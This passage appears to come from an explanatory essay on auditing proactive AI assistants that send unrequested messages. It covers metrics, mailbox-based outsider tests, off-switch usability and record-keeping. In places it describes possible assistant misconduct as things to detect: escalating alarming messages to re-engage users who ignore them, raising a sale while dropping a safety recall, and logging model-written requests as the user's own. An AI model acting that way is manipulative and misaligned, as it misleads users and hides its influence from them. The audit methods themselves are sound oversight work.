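Reliance takes longer to appear. Suppose people miss 10% of their deadlines before they have an assistant and 6% while they have it. If the company switches the messages off after six months and people then miss 13%, they have probably stopped keeping track themselves. The study also needs a group that never had the assistant, in case everyone was busier during that period. With one deadline per person, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a good chance of telling 13% from 10%.

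To measure attention, researchers can ask people each week to name, without looking at their phones, the matters they most need to deal with. If people who received the assistant's brief mostly name what was in it, and people whose brief the company held back name a wider range, the assistant has narrowed what people attend to. This isn't always bad, since a café owner with one urgent problem may be better off forgetting the other 40 items for a day. The researchers should therefore also ask somebody who knows the person's affairs, such as a business partner, which matters were important.

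### Measures and controls for unrequested messages

A company that sends such messages could start by publishing how many of them nobody requested. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 messages in a week: 700 replies, 180 scheduled updates on subjects the users named, 60 scheduled digests on subjects the system picked, and 60 messages the system sent on its own initiative. In this example, 6% of the messages were wholly unrequested, but the system picked the subject of 12% of all messages and 40% of the 300 that weren't replies. A careful report would give all these figures.

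An assessment would also report the share of unrequested messages for each person, because in a combined figure, people who ask many questions can hide what happens to everyone else. If one user gets 100 replies and 10 unrequested messages, the unrequested share is 9%. If another gets two replies and 10 unrequested messages, it is 83%. Their combined share is 16%, far below the second user's.

In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature of its coding tool Codex that predicts the user's next message and lets them accept it by pressing tab. The feature is on by default for users who have it. As with suggested follow-up questions, requests that a model wrote may appear in the log as the user's own.

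Messages that promote the assistant itself should also have their own category. Siegler praises Instinct, a startup with a similar product, for contacting people from the start to tell them what it can do. Such messages may be welcome to new users, but after six months they probably benefit the company more than the user.

To compare subjects across users, raters should label each message by what it is about rather than how it is worded, as in the example of the tired users. Some overlap is harmless. For example, nearly everyone's brief may rightly mention tax in the week before returns are due. The overlap to investigate is what remains after removing shared deadlines and major news, particularly among users whose emails and calendars have little in common.

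Outsiders can test how an assistant chooses which subjects to raise by opening several accounts, connecting each one to a mailbox they control, and sending every mailbox the same 20 emails over a week. These might include a safety recall of a child's car seat, a higher insurance premium, a sale on televisions and a request from a colleague. Ordinary people who don't know what the assistant did then rank the emails by importance. If the assistant raises the sale and leaves out the recall in most of the accounts, investigators can tell, without seeing any code, that something is wrong with how it chooses subjects. Repeating the test with different interests in each account's memory would show how much personalisation changes the result.

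The investigator can use the same accounts to test what the assistant does when people don't respond, by opening every message on half of them and ignoring every message on the others for four weeks. If the ignored accounts get 14 messages in the first week and three in the fourth, the assistant is reducing its messages in response. If they get 14 and then 22, or the subject lines become more alarming, the messages are probably meant to win the user back. Silence is ambiguous, though, because someone may have read the text about the bill on a locked screen and phoned the provider, or may have decided that the bill didn't matter. The investigator should count second reminders about matters like an expiring health permit, which are reasonable, separately from those about matters like a television sale, which are hard to defend.

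Siegler expects companies to hold back because people who get annoying or creepy messages will turn the service off. That threat restrains companies only if the service is easy to turn off. One Pulse setting removed it from the main window but left it available from the sidebar. Another, labeled "Reference memories in Suggestions", disabled Pulse and also stopped ChatGPT from using memories in its other suggestions. A user who wanted to stop the morning cards might not have guessed from the label that this setting would do it.

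An investigator can time how long a new user takes to stop messages about one subject, to stop texts while keeping the morning brief, and to stop all unrequested messages while keeping memory for ordinary questions. The last test is the most revealing, because a person who has to give up memory to stop the messages may decide to put up with them. The investigator should also check when the change takes effect. With Pulse, OpenAI aimed to act on a request by the next morning if the user made it before 10 p.m.

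Good records would make these assistants easier to assess. Meta promises Muse's users a complete list of what the assistant has done and plans to do, which helps them find out why an email went out. To find out why they never heard about the car seat, they would also need to see which subjects the assistant considered and dropped. For each message, a company could store those subjects, the trigger and the reason for the choice, and show this record to the user on request. The record would contain sensitive details from people's inboxes, so it should have the same protection as the inbox and a fixed deletion date. A month would be long enough for most complaints, whereas Pulse's cards lasted a day.
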